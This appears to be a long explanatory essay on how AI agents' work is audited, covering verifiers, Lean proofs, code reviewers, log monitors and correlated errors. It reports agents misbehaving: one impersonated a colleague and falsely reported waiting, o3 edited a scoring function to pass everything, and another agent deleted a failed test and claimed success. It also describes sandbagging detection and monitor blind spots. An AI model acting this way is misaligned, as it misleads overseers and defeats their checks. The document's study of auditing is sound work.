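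### Checking the world instead of the report

Some errors never appear in what an agent writes about its work. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

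Each of those reports looks reasonable. An auditor that opened the chat would see that the message went to the wrong person, and one that checked the user directory would find the renamed account. The agent had no permission to change that account, so the auditor should check for side effects even after a task succeeds.

A tool's report of success can mislead in a similar way. In several of the failed runs, an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real value, such as a description of a file path instead of an actual path, and the tool still reported success. The auditor has to look for the result itself, such as the file the tool was supposed to create.

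An auditor must also examine the version that will be released. A worker may change a program just after it passes its tests, and the pipeline then releases a version that nobody has tested. To avoid this, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, freeze the work during review. Their reviewer agent can read the candidate solution but not edit it, which also stops it from fixing a fault instead of reporting it.

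### Was this the task?

If an agent correctly answers the wrong question, an auditor can't easily tell from the answer alone. About a fifth of the CaptainAgent failures began when the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task. An auditor given the same version of the task can't detect the error.

Workers can also end up solving an easier problem than the one they were given. QED's developers saw models add an assumption, weaken a conclusion or prove a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. Because each step of such a proof may be valid, QED's verifier starts with the user's own statement and compares it, word by word, with what the proof establishes. It automatically fails the proof if it finds any discrepancy. An auditor needs the original request to make this comparison, since a worker's summary of the task may already contain the change.

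Comparing an answer with the request cannot correct a bad request. If the investment firm asks for "growth" without specifying revenue or profit, the report can match the request and still disappoint the client.

### Fewer questions at a time

*QED* reports poor results from giving an auditor one long instruction to check everything. A single verifier spread its attention over the problem statement, the citations, the structure and every step of the argument, and it missed critical faults.

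The developers split the work into two stages. A structural verifier checks the statement, the citations, whether the answer is complete, and how the proof divides into smaller claims. It also applies any rules that human experts have added. If the proof passes, a second verifier checks it step by step. This second check takes more work, so it runs only on proofs that at least address the right problem.

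QED also makes the prover mark its most difficult original steps and write them out in full. The verifier checks the marked steps for vague phrases such as "clearly" and looks for hard steps that the prover left unmarked. In one trial without this rule, the prover wrote a full argument for the easier half of a result but only sketched the harder half.

In runs where GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians later upheld all 17. This is a strong result on research problems, but the sample is small. Even if 16 percent of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all 17 were correct. The figures also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. QED's developers report that dividing the checks between agents solved a recurring problem, but their trials with parts of the system removed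 covered only two math problems and did not test one agent doing all the checks.

Another way to focus an auditor is to give it a short list of criteria suited to the task. In *MASRubric*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) draw these criteria from a system's past failures. They run the system on problems with known answers, then a stronger model, GPT-5.4, reads the failed runs and writes the criteria. Each criterion describes a misconception, when it tends to arise, and a check that would expose it. For the retailer report, one criterion might be that whenever a page compares two years, the auditor checks whether the later accounts restate the earlier figure.

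When an agent produces a message, the system finds criteria that match the situation and keeps at most five for mathematics or three for code. The auditor judges the message against each criterion separately. A mathematical message passes if it meets at least 60 percent of its criteria, while code must meet all of them. If the message fails, the system sends it back to the agent with the auditor's reasons, for up to three rounds. If it still fails, the system withholds it.

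The team tested variations of this on nine sets of mathematics problems, with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as both worker and auditor:

| What the auditor checked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No audit | 50.86% |
| Up to seven matched criteria | 51.39% |
| One to five criteria chosen at random | 51.65% |
| One general question about logical correctness | 52.35% |
| Up to five matched criteria | 53.69% |

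The matched criteria did best, and raising the limit to seven removed most of the benefit. But the differences are small. Two of the nine sets contain only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.37 points. The single general question produced more than half of the total gain. The full system used 2.63 times as many tokens as the system without an audit.

Requiring a mathematical message to meet every criterion lowered average accuracy to 52.31 percent, which suggests that some of the auditor's objections were wrong. The criteria seem to carry over to another model, since accuracy rose from 52.56 to 56.29 percent when the team reused them unchanged on the larger Qwen3-14B. A list drawn from past failures still gives an auditor no guidance on mistakes the system has not made before.

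### When software gives the verdict

For some questions, an ordinary program can replace the auditor's judgement. For handoffs, *Maat* lists programmatic checks that an output contains every required field, meets requirements set at the start, and keeps names consistent from one agent to the next. *Maat* matches these checks to several MAST failures, including missing verification, but it presents the match as conceptual and doesn't report how often the checks would catch those failures.

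Mathematics allows a far more complete check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents can write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. It rejects a proof with a missing step, however persuasive the surrounding explanation is. The check doesn't depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the proof or of any other model, so it works even when the model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

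People rarely used to check new mathematics with formal proofs because writing them took so much work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes the work as excruciatingly tedious until very recently. AI has now settled quite a few conjectures with Lean proofs.

The kernel checks a proof against the theorem as written, but the writer may have written the wrong theorem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent translated this into Lean with a definition of "prime" that wrongly included every odd number. The statement would be easy to prove, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof even though it didn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

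Zhang, Xiong and colleagues guard against part of this problem with Comparator, a program from Lean's developers. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement, so a worker can't pass by proving an easier theorem. It also restricts the axioms the proof may use, because Lean can accept a proof that relies on an unjustified axiom the worker added. Then it runs Lean's kernel on the proof.

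Someone still has to write the trusted statement. For physics problems, the team has an agent translate the text and figures into Lean, and a reviewer agent compares the translation with the original. The reviewer rejects a statement that omits a physical law, leaves out a value from a figure, is true by definition, or assumes the answer. Once the reviewer approves the statement, it cannot be changed, and the worker can supply only the proof. This process still relies on a model's judgement, but about one short statement instead of a long argument.

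GPT-5.6 solved 251 of the 304 research-level theorems in Lean-Eval with this system, compared with 112 in its official result. Besides formal checking, the system gave the model a library of earlier results and repeated attempts with feedback, so checking accounts for only some of the difference.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that they can give a fluid infinite speed at some point. Specialists would normally need a long time to read such a proof, but OpenAI published a Lean version alongside the conventional paper. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify the result, and anyone can now run the check from a public repository. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave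 mathematicians confidence in the proof, and Scientific American writes that it "all but guarantees its correctness".

Readers still have to check whether the Lean theorem matches the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them resolves it. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while A and B concern a fluid with no such force. A mathematician can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the official text far faster than they could follow the proof.

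Lean cannot settle the dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Levent Alpöge on a related problem, alleges that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of their method, and OpenAI denies it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that both projects relied heavily on Lean. But Lean's kernel examines only a theorem and its proof. An investigator would need a record of how the work was done to find out where an idea came from.

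## How many errors do auditor agents catch, and at what cost?

Unlike Lean's kernel, an auditor agent offers no guarantee, so its developer has to measure what share of faults it catches (its recall), how often it objects to sound work, and what the checking costs. Recall is the hardest to measure because nobody has a full list of the faults in real work. Most recall figures come from faults that somebody had already found or planted, which are probably easier to catch than those nobody has found.

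### A code reviewer tuned for precision

OpenAI trained an auditor to review code as part of Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they gave up some recall to raise its precision. Programmers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. The team therefore wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit to the programmer outweighed the expected cost:

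expected value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is what the programmer saves by learning of a real bug, *V* is the effort of checking the comment, and *F* is the further damage from a false alarm. The expected value is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would take up 30 minutes of the programmer's time later, the reviewer should mention it only if the comment is at least 60 percent likely to be right. If the bug would take up 100 hours, a 0.5 percent chance is enough. The reviewer should therefore favour precision for everyday bugs and recall for disasters. Some correct comments are still not worth making, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

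OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train its code-writing models. It accepts more false alarms there because no programmer has to read them.

Earlier code reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct and still break another file that depends on it. When OpenAI let GPT-5 read all of a project's files and run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. Developers can also tell the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical bugs, or as many findings as possible, but such instructions only trade recall against precision, while access to the files and the ability to run code improved both.

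In everyday use, the reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change their code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests. The 46 and 53 percent figures are only rough substitutes for precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about an unimportant bug or follow a wrong one. Anthropic's figure for Code Review counts the findings that engineers marked as incorrect, so developers can't use it to compare the two products.

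Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall while varying how many tokens the reviewer could use. The test bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that Codex uses to write code, and a higher token limit mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the argument that refuting work takes less effort than producing it. But recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the token limit shrank.

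An AI reviewer had already found every bug in that test, so the test can't measure how many bugs AI reviewers miss. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but they give no number.

### Stronger workers make errors that are harder to catch

The lower recall on Codex's own code fits a pattern that *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found across many models. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems as a worker and judged solutions from all 15 models as an auditor. The problems had known answers and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. An auditor saw the problem and a proposed solution, but not the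 right answer, and reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting the solution.

Recall fell sharply as the workers got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak worker, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Zhou and colleagues compared recall on problems where every worker had given at least one wrong solution, so the gap does not arise because the strong worker fails only on harder problems. Nearly all the auditors showed the same decline in all three subjects.

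Weak models tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves from one step to the next. A strong model may overlook a case near the start and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole solution reads well. The writer of the retailer report made this kind of error by calculating correctly from an outdated figure. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' work.

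The same auditor can therefore miss nearly as many errors from a better worker as from a worse one. Suppose a weak worker gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and the auditor catches 68 percent of the errors. About 13 errors then reach a client who relies on the auditor's approval. If a strong worker gets only 15 wrong but the auditor catches 17 percent of them, about 12 reach the client. The strong worker is still far more useful, because it solves 85 problems instead of 60.

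False alarms depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem. Auditors often worked out their own answer and compared it with the worker's. On hard problems, their own answer was more likely to be wrong, which led them to reject correct work. In one group of hard problems, 39.1 percent of the auditors' false alarms contained such a mistake.

Stronger auditors did better on average, and improved most steadily on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These models are well behind today's best, so the exact rates have surely changed. The tendency for stronger workers' errors to be harder to catch seems more durable, since Zhou and colleagues found it again with models trained for long reasoning and with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

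### Auditors that read agents' logs

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested newer auditors on a different job. Their auditors read logs of agents at work and looked for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The logs came from MALT, a collection that the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) built from 21 models' attempts at software and research tasks.

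In one of these logs, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that could solve a programming contest problem. The model noticed that it shared a software package with the program that graded it and edited the scoring function to pass every submission. All the auditors Hall and Thompson asked recognised this as cheating.

An auditor can be made stricter or more lenient, so its recall means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of sound logs it flags. In METR's original tests, the best auditors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad logs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5,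 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson think different instructions might have changed that, but they stayed close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

The lower figure for sandbagging makes sense because a deliberately bad answer can look just like an honest failure. METR found that auditors needed to see the worker's private reasoning to detect sandbagging well. Seeing that reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

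Both figures probably overstate how well auditors would do on ordinary work. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging. It made most of its examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and having another model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. METR warns that many of these cases are obvious. The 103 reward hacking examples were natural, but METR found them by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to sort the logs. It could easily have missed cheating that left an ordinary score and no telltale words.

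### When faults are rare

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent sounds low, but what it means in practice depends on how much of the work is faulty. Suppose that agents produce 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty, and that an auditor has 98 percent recall and objects to 5 percent of the sound outputs:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor objects | 196 | 490 | 686 |
| Auditor accepts | 4 | 9,310 | 9,314 |
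| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The auditor catches nearly every fault, but only 196 of its 686 objections, or 29 percent, are right. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. The auditor would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 2 percent for half of its objections to be right, and to about 0.2 percent for nine in ten to be right.

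A 2 percent rate of serious faults is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overstatements of success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

The auditor in the table is still useful. A person reading only the flagged outputs would find one fault in every 3.5, compared with one in every 50 when reading at random. Only 4 of the 9,314 accepted outputs are faulty, but that low rate depends on the auditor's high recall. If its recall were 17 percent, as Qwen2.5-72B's was against its strong worker, and its false-alarm rate stayed the same, 166 faults would get through. About 1.8 percent of the accepted outputs would be faulty, hardly better than the 2 percent before the audit.

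A second check can raise precision with little extra work, because it covers only the flagged outputs. If another auditor with the same rates read those 686 outputs, it would flag 192 of the faulty ones again and about 25 of the sound ones, so 89 percent of the outputs flagged twice would be faulty. This calculation assumes that the two auditors' mistakes are independent.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, because the false alarms pile up as the auditor gets stricter. They consider the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. A good estimate is possible even when most of the individual objections are wrong, as long as the error rates are known:

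share of faulty outputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The auditor in the example flags 6.86 percent of the outputs. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 5 percent leaves 1.86 percent, and dividing that by 0.93 gives 2 percent, the true share of outputs with errors. This calculation doesn't require checking which of the 686 objections are right.

This method needs an accurate false-alarm rate. If the auditor objected to 4 percent of sound outputs while its developer believed the rate was 5 percent, it would flag 588 outputs and the formula would give a fault rate of 0.9 percent, less than half the true rate. Someone therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate by checking a sample of apparently sound work by hand, because unchecked labels may be too inaccurate. METR estimates that 6 percent of the logs it presumed to be sound are mislabeled, which is more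 than the false-alarm rate in its tests, so it reported results only on logs that people had reviewed.

Training can also push an auditor towards false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors that question another model to uncover unwanted behaviour. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results when they had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm rate stayed low only when training included cases with nothing to find. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. A developer may therefore be able to cut the cost of auditing by training a small auditor well.

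### Would the same compute do more elsewhere?

Each catch also costs more when faults are rare. At $20 per review, the middle of the price range for Anthropic's Code Review, auditing all 10,000 outputs would cost $200,000, or about $1,020 per fault caught, not counting time spent on the 490 false alarms. If a fifth of the outputs were faulty, the same auditor would catch each fault for about $102. Long logs can cost much more to audit. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use for one incident investigation, according to Hall and Thompson.

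The developer could instead spend the money on a better worker, several attempts at each task, or more time for one agent. In the early experiment by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote beat a debate between agents, which suggested that checking isn't always the best use of extra compute.

Checking can partly make up for a weaker worker. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out wrong solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 afterwards. On complete sets of problems, the gap usually shrank by only 30 to 50 percent. Filtering helped the strongest workers much less, adding at most about 10 points. There, GPT-4o was barely more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because neither caught many of the errors.

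Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent. All of them ran on GPT-4.1 and had access to the same tools. The team ran each design three times on 3,302 tasks, which included mathematics, programming, reading and following instructions:

| Design | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
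| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which gradually rewrites its agents' instructions, beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. The single agent used about 31,000 tokens for each correct answer, while each additional correct answer from EvoAgent took about 207,000.

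The averages hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, beat the single agent by 22 percentage points at following detailed instructions. But on problems from a mathematics competition, it scored 4 percent, compared with 49 percent for the single agent.

One of ChatEval's problems was that it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 arithmetic problems from one run. ChatEval changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right. In one case, the agents' replies still contained the correct answer, but the final output did not. A developer can easily check for this by counting changes in both directions on problems with known answers.

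The study doesn't isolate the value of an auditor, since the designs differ in much more than checking. Fu and colleagues also rebuilt the designs inside their own test system and limited the steps in each agent run, rather than giving every design the same number of tokens. A different task or model can change the ranking. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require research and tools, Jarvis scored 46.7 percent with GPT-4.1, and the single agent scored 37.6 percent. When the team switched to Qwen3-32B, all six designs did worse than the single agent. Both GAIA comparisons come from single runs.

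Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled more of these differences. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total number of steps. They studied four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team combines the centralised and decentralised designs.

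According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For instance, independent teams failed 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents 53.4 percent. After accounting for efficiency and other factors, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the token-based figures and performance.

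A coordinator that checks the work is better than no check at all, then, but a centralised team seldom beat a single agent:

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

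The results depended on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company filings and a third could study operations, while the coordinator combined what they found. Much of the gain presumably came from dividing the work rather than checking it. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. The team had separate agents look up the recipe and check the inventory, and it used up its budget on messages about things any of them could see immediately.

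Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of tasks. Anthropic's builder agent, which no longer needed its evaluator on easier tasks, is consistent with this estimate. But the threshold is only a rough guide, because the model behind it explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results. In the command-line tasks, the centralised team did worse than the single agent even though the single agent's success rate was well below 45 percent. Each combination was tested on only 20 problems for the software and command-line tasks. The teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

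Neither study shows that auditing in general is a waste of compute. Most of their tasks have one scored answer, and a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. If a false figure would badly hurt an investment firm, the firm might pay four times as much for a report with fewer errors, even if the auditor sometimes blocked a good report.

### Checking by risk

If catching a fault is expensive where faults are rare, a developer can save money by checking low-risk work lightly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for code with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Over a year, code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 percent, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase. Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of changes they reviewed within 24 hours fell.

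RADAR decides which code changes can go ahead without waiting for a person. It first excludes some kinds, such as changes to open-source code or to code covered by financial reporting rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a production incident, a failure in Meta's live services. For human-written code, only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest risk normally qualify. For code from automated tools, the limit is usually 20 percent, or 50 percent for tools with a good record.

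An auditor agent then reads the code. It approves a change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the agent's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or security flaw, sends the change to a human reviewer. Some changes skip the auditor. If an ordinary program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, Meta reviews the program once instead of reviewing every change.

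Meta also requires that, over the previous 60 days, changes from a tool that writes code with AI caused no incidents and that engineers seldom rejected or reversed them. It limits how many of the tool's changes can go through each day. After approval, a delay gives a person time to stop the change.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into Meta's code. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. Median review time, including waiting, was 35 percent lower than with human review. Adams and colleagues also report that the time until a change was closed fell by "over 330%", which can't be literally right because no time can fall by more than 100 percent.

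The choice of changes could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference in incident rates. RADAR handles changes that a model has already picked out as unlikely to cause incidents, while the comparison group includes the dangerous ones. In an example from Adams and colleagues, their risk model aims to catch 60 percent of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10 percent of all changes. The flagged changes would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, before any auditor had read either group. RADAR's normal limits are much stricter, and it also excludes sensitive code, so a fiftyfold difference could arise even if the auditor approved everything it saw.

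Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, so unseen differences between the groups may affect the results. They also report that experts examined the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that human review would not have prevented them. If so, the experts' finding is better evidence than the incident rate, although it relies on judgement after the fact.

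Meta later expanded eligibility from the lowest-risk 25 percent of changes to the lowest-risk 50 percent. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer, but they give one incident rate for all the changes RADAR has reviewed, not separate rates for before and after the expansion. A more convincing test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the incidents that followed with those from the changes RADAR handled alone. Incidents in this group are rare, so the sample would have to be large, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

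## Why do auditors built on the same model miss the same errors?

Agents' mistakes are rarely independent, especially when the agents share a base model and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. The earlier calculations for voting panels and repeat checks assumed that the mistakes were independent.

### How shared misses add up

A faulty output gets past an auditor only if the worker makes an error and the auditor then accepts it:

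share of outputs that are faulty and pass = worker's error rate × chance that the auditor accepts, given that this worker erred

An auditor's chance of accepting a faulty output depends on which worker produced it. Suppose a developer tests an auditor on equal numbers of errors from five workers, one of which runs on the auditor's own base model. The auditor misses 60 percent of that worker's errors and 10 percent of everyone else's, so its average miss rate is 20 percent. If the worker on the same base model gets 10 percent of its outputs wrong, a developer relying on the average would expect 2 percent of its outputs to be faulty and pass, when the true figure is 6 percent.

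An auditor can have high overall accuracy and still miss every error. If a worker is right 90 percent of the time, an auditor that accepts all of its work is also right 90 percent of the time.

The same problem arises when a developer adds another auditor. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of faulty outputs that two auditors miss. The correlation between their misses, written φ (phi), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both auditors miss exactly the same outputs. Then

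share of faulty outputs that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The product *m*₁*m*₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest is extra overlap from shared mistakes. If each auditor misses 20 percent of the faulty outputs, the results are:

| Correlation φ | Faulty outputs that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.34 | 9.4% |
| 0.53 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

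Out of 100 faulty outputs, the original auditor misses 20. A second auditor whose errors are independent would catch 16 of those, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.53 with the original's would catch only 7 or 8. That correlation is illustrative but realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the errors of nine models in pairs and found correlations from 0.16 to 0.60.

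### Leniency, blind spots and style

An auditor can accept a wrong answer for several reasons. It may be lenient and accept nearly everything, whoever wrote it. In the retailer example, such an auditor would accept any plausible growth rate. It may share a blind spot with the worker, because their base model lacks a fact or tends to make a certain mistaken inference. It would then confirm the outdated $40 million. Or it may prefer text that resembles its own writing, whatever the content, and would trust the page because it reads well.

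Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly separated these causes in *Verification Mirage*. They gave six small open-weight models questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without seeing the correct answers.

On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers, and in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Many of the verdicts also depended little on the details of the image. When the researchers replaced the image with a similar one, 66.4 percent of the mistaken approvals and 70.4 percent of the correct ones stayed the same.

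A auditor that is lenient in general would be equally lenient toward every worker's errors. To test whether auditors are more lenient toward their own model's errors, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six models, with the source of each answer hidden. They adjusted for how lenient each auditor was overall and for how hard each worker's errors were for all auditors to catch. After adjustment, the odds that an auditor would accept a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer came from its own model. An auditor that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own model's.

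A worker's commitment to its earlier answer can't explain this result, because the auditor had a fresh context and did not know where the answer came from. The auditor may instead share the worker's blind spots, or it may prefer text written in its own style. To test for blind spots, the researchers had the models answer the questions again without seeing the wrong answer. In 79.0 percent of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. A preference for style can't explain this overlap, because the models had no earlier answer to read.

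Blind spots are therefore common, although a preference for style may still explain part of the higher odds. A developer could test this by having another model reword the answers before the audit. Rewording should reduce the auditor's bias towards its own model if that bias comes from style, but it wouldn't remove a blind spot.

Blind spots also limit what a review loop can correct. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted at the end. The models corrected at most 5.9 percent of them. The exact rates probably don't apply to other work, because the models were small and medical images are unusually hard for them. In a comparison, five of the models accepted wrong answers about medical images at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher than for general images.

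### Programs that fail together

Two authors can make the same mistake even if they don't share a model. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same safety-critical program. Engineers then plan to run all the versions at once and use the output that most of them produce. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All 27 had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran them on the same million test cases.

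Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom was not the cause.

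Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also hypothesize that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. This would make an auditor's job harder, because the errors left in a worker's finished output would be the ones that similar agents tend to overlook.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper had limited its conclusion to one small program, and it rejected only the assumption that the versions fail independently, not the method itself.

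*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI agent systems, running on a range of models. The systems wrote the same program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test cases. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

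Most of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages. Among pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

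Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since one program produced more than half of all the individual failures. About 68 percent of the groups never failed. The others failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs because of a common fault that voting did not remove.

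Solutions share more errors when one model writes all of them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems, then took majority votes among groups of five solutions. The votes achieved 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given when the solutions came from different models, but only 24 percent when they all came from one.

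Asking the models to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, made almost no difference to how often their programs failed on the same tests. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allows. An auditor that checks an answer by working it out again is much like another model writing the same program, so sceptical instructions alone are unlikely to make its errors independent.

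### Different developers, the same wrong answer

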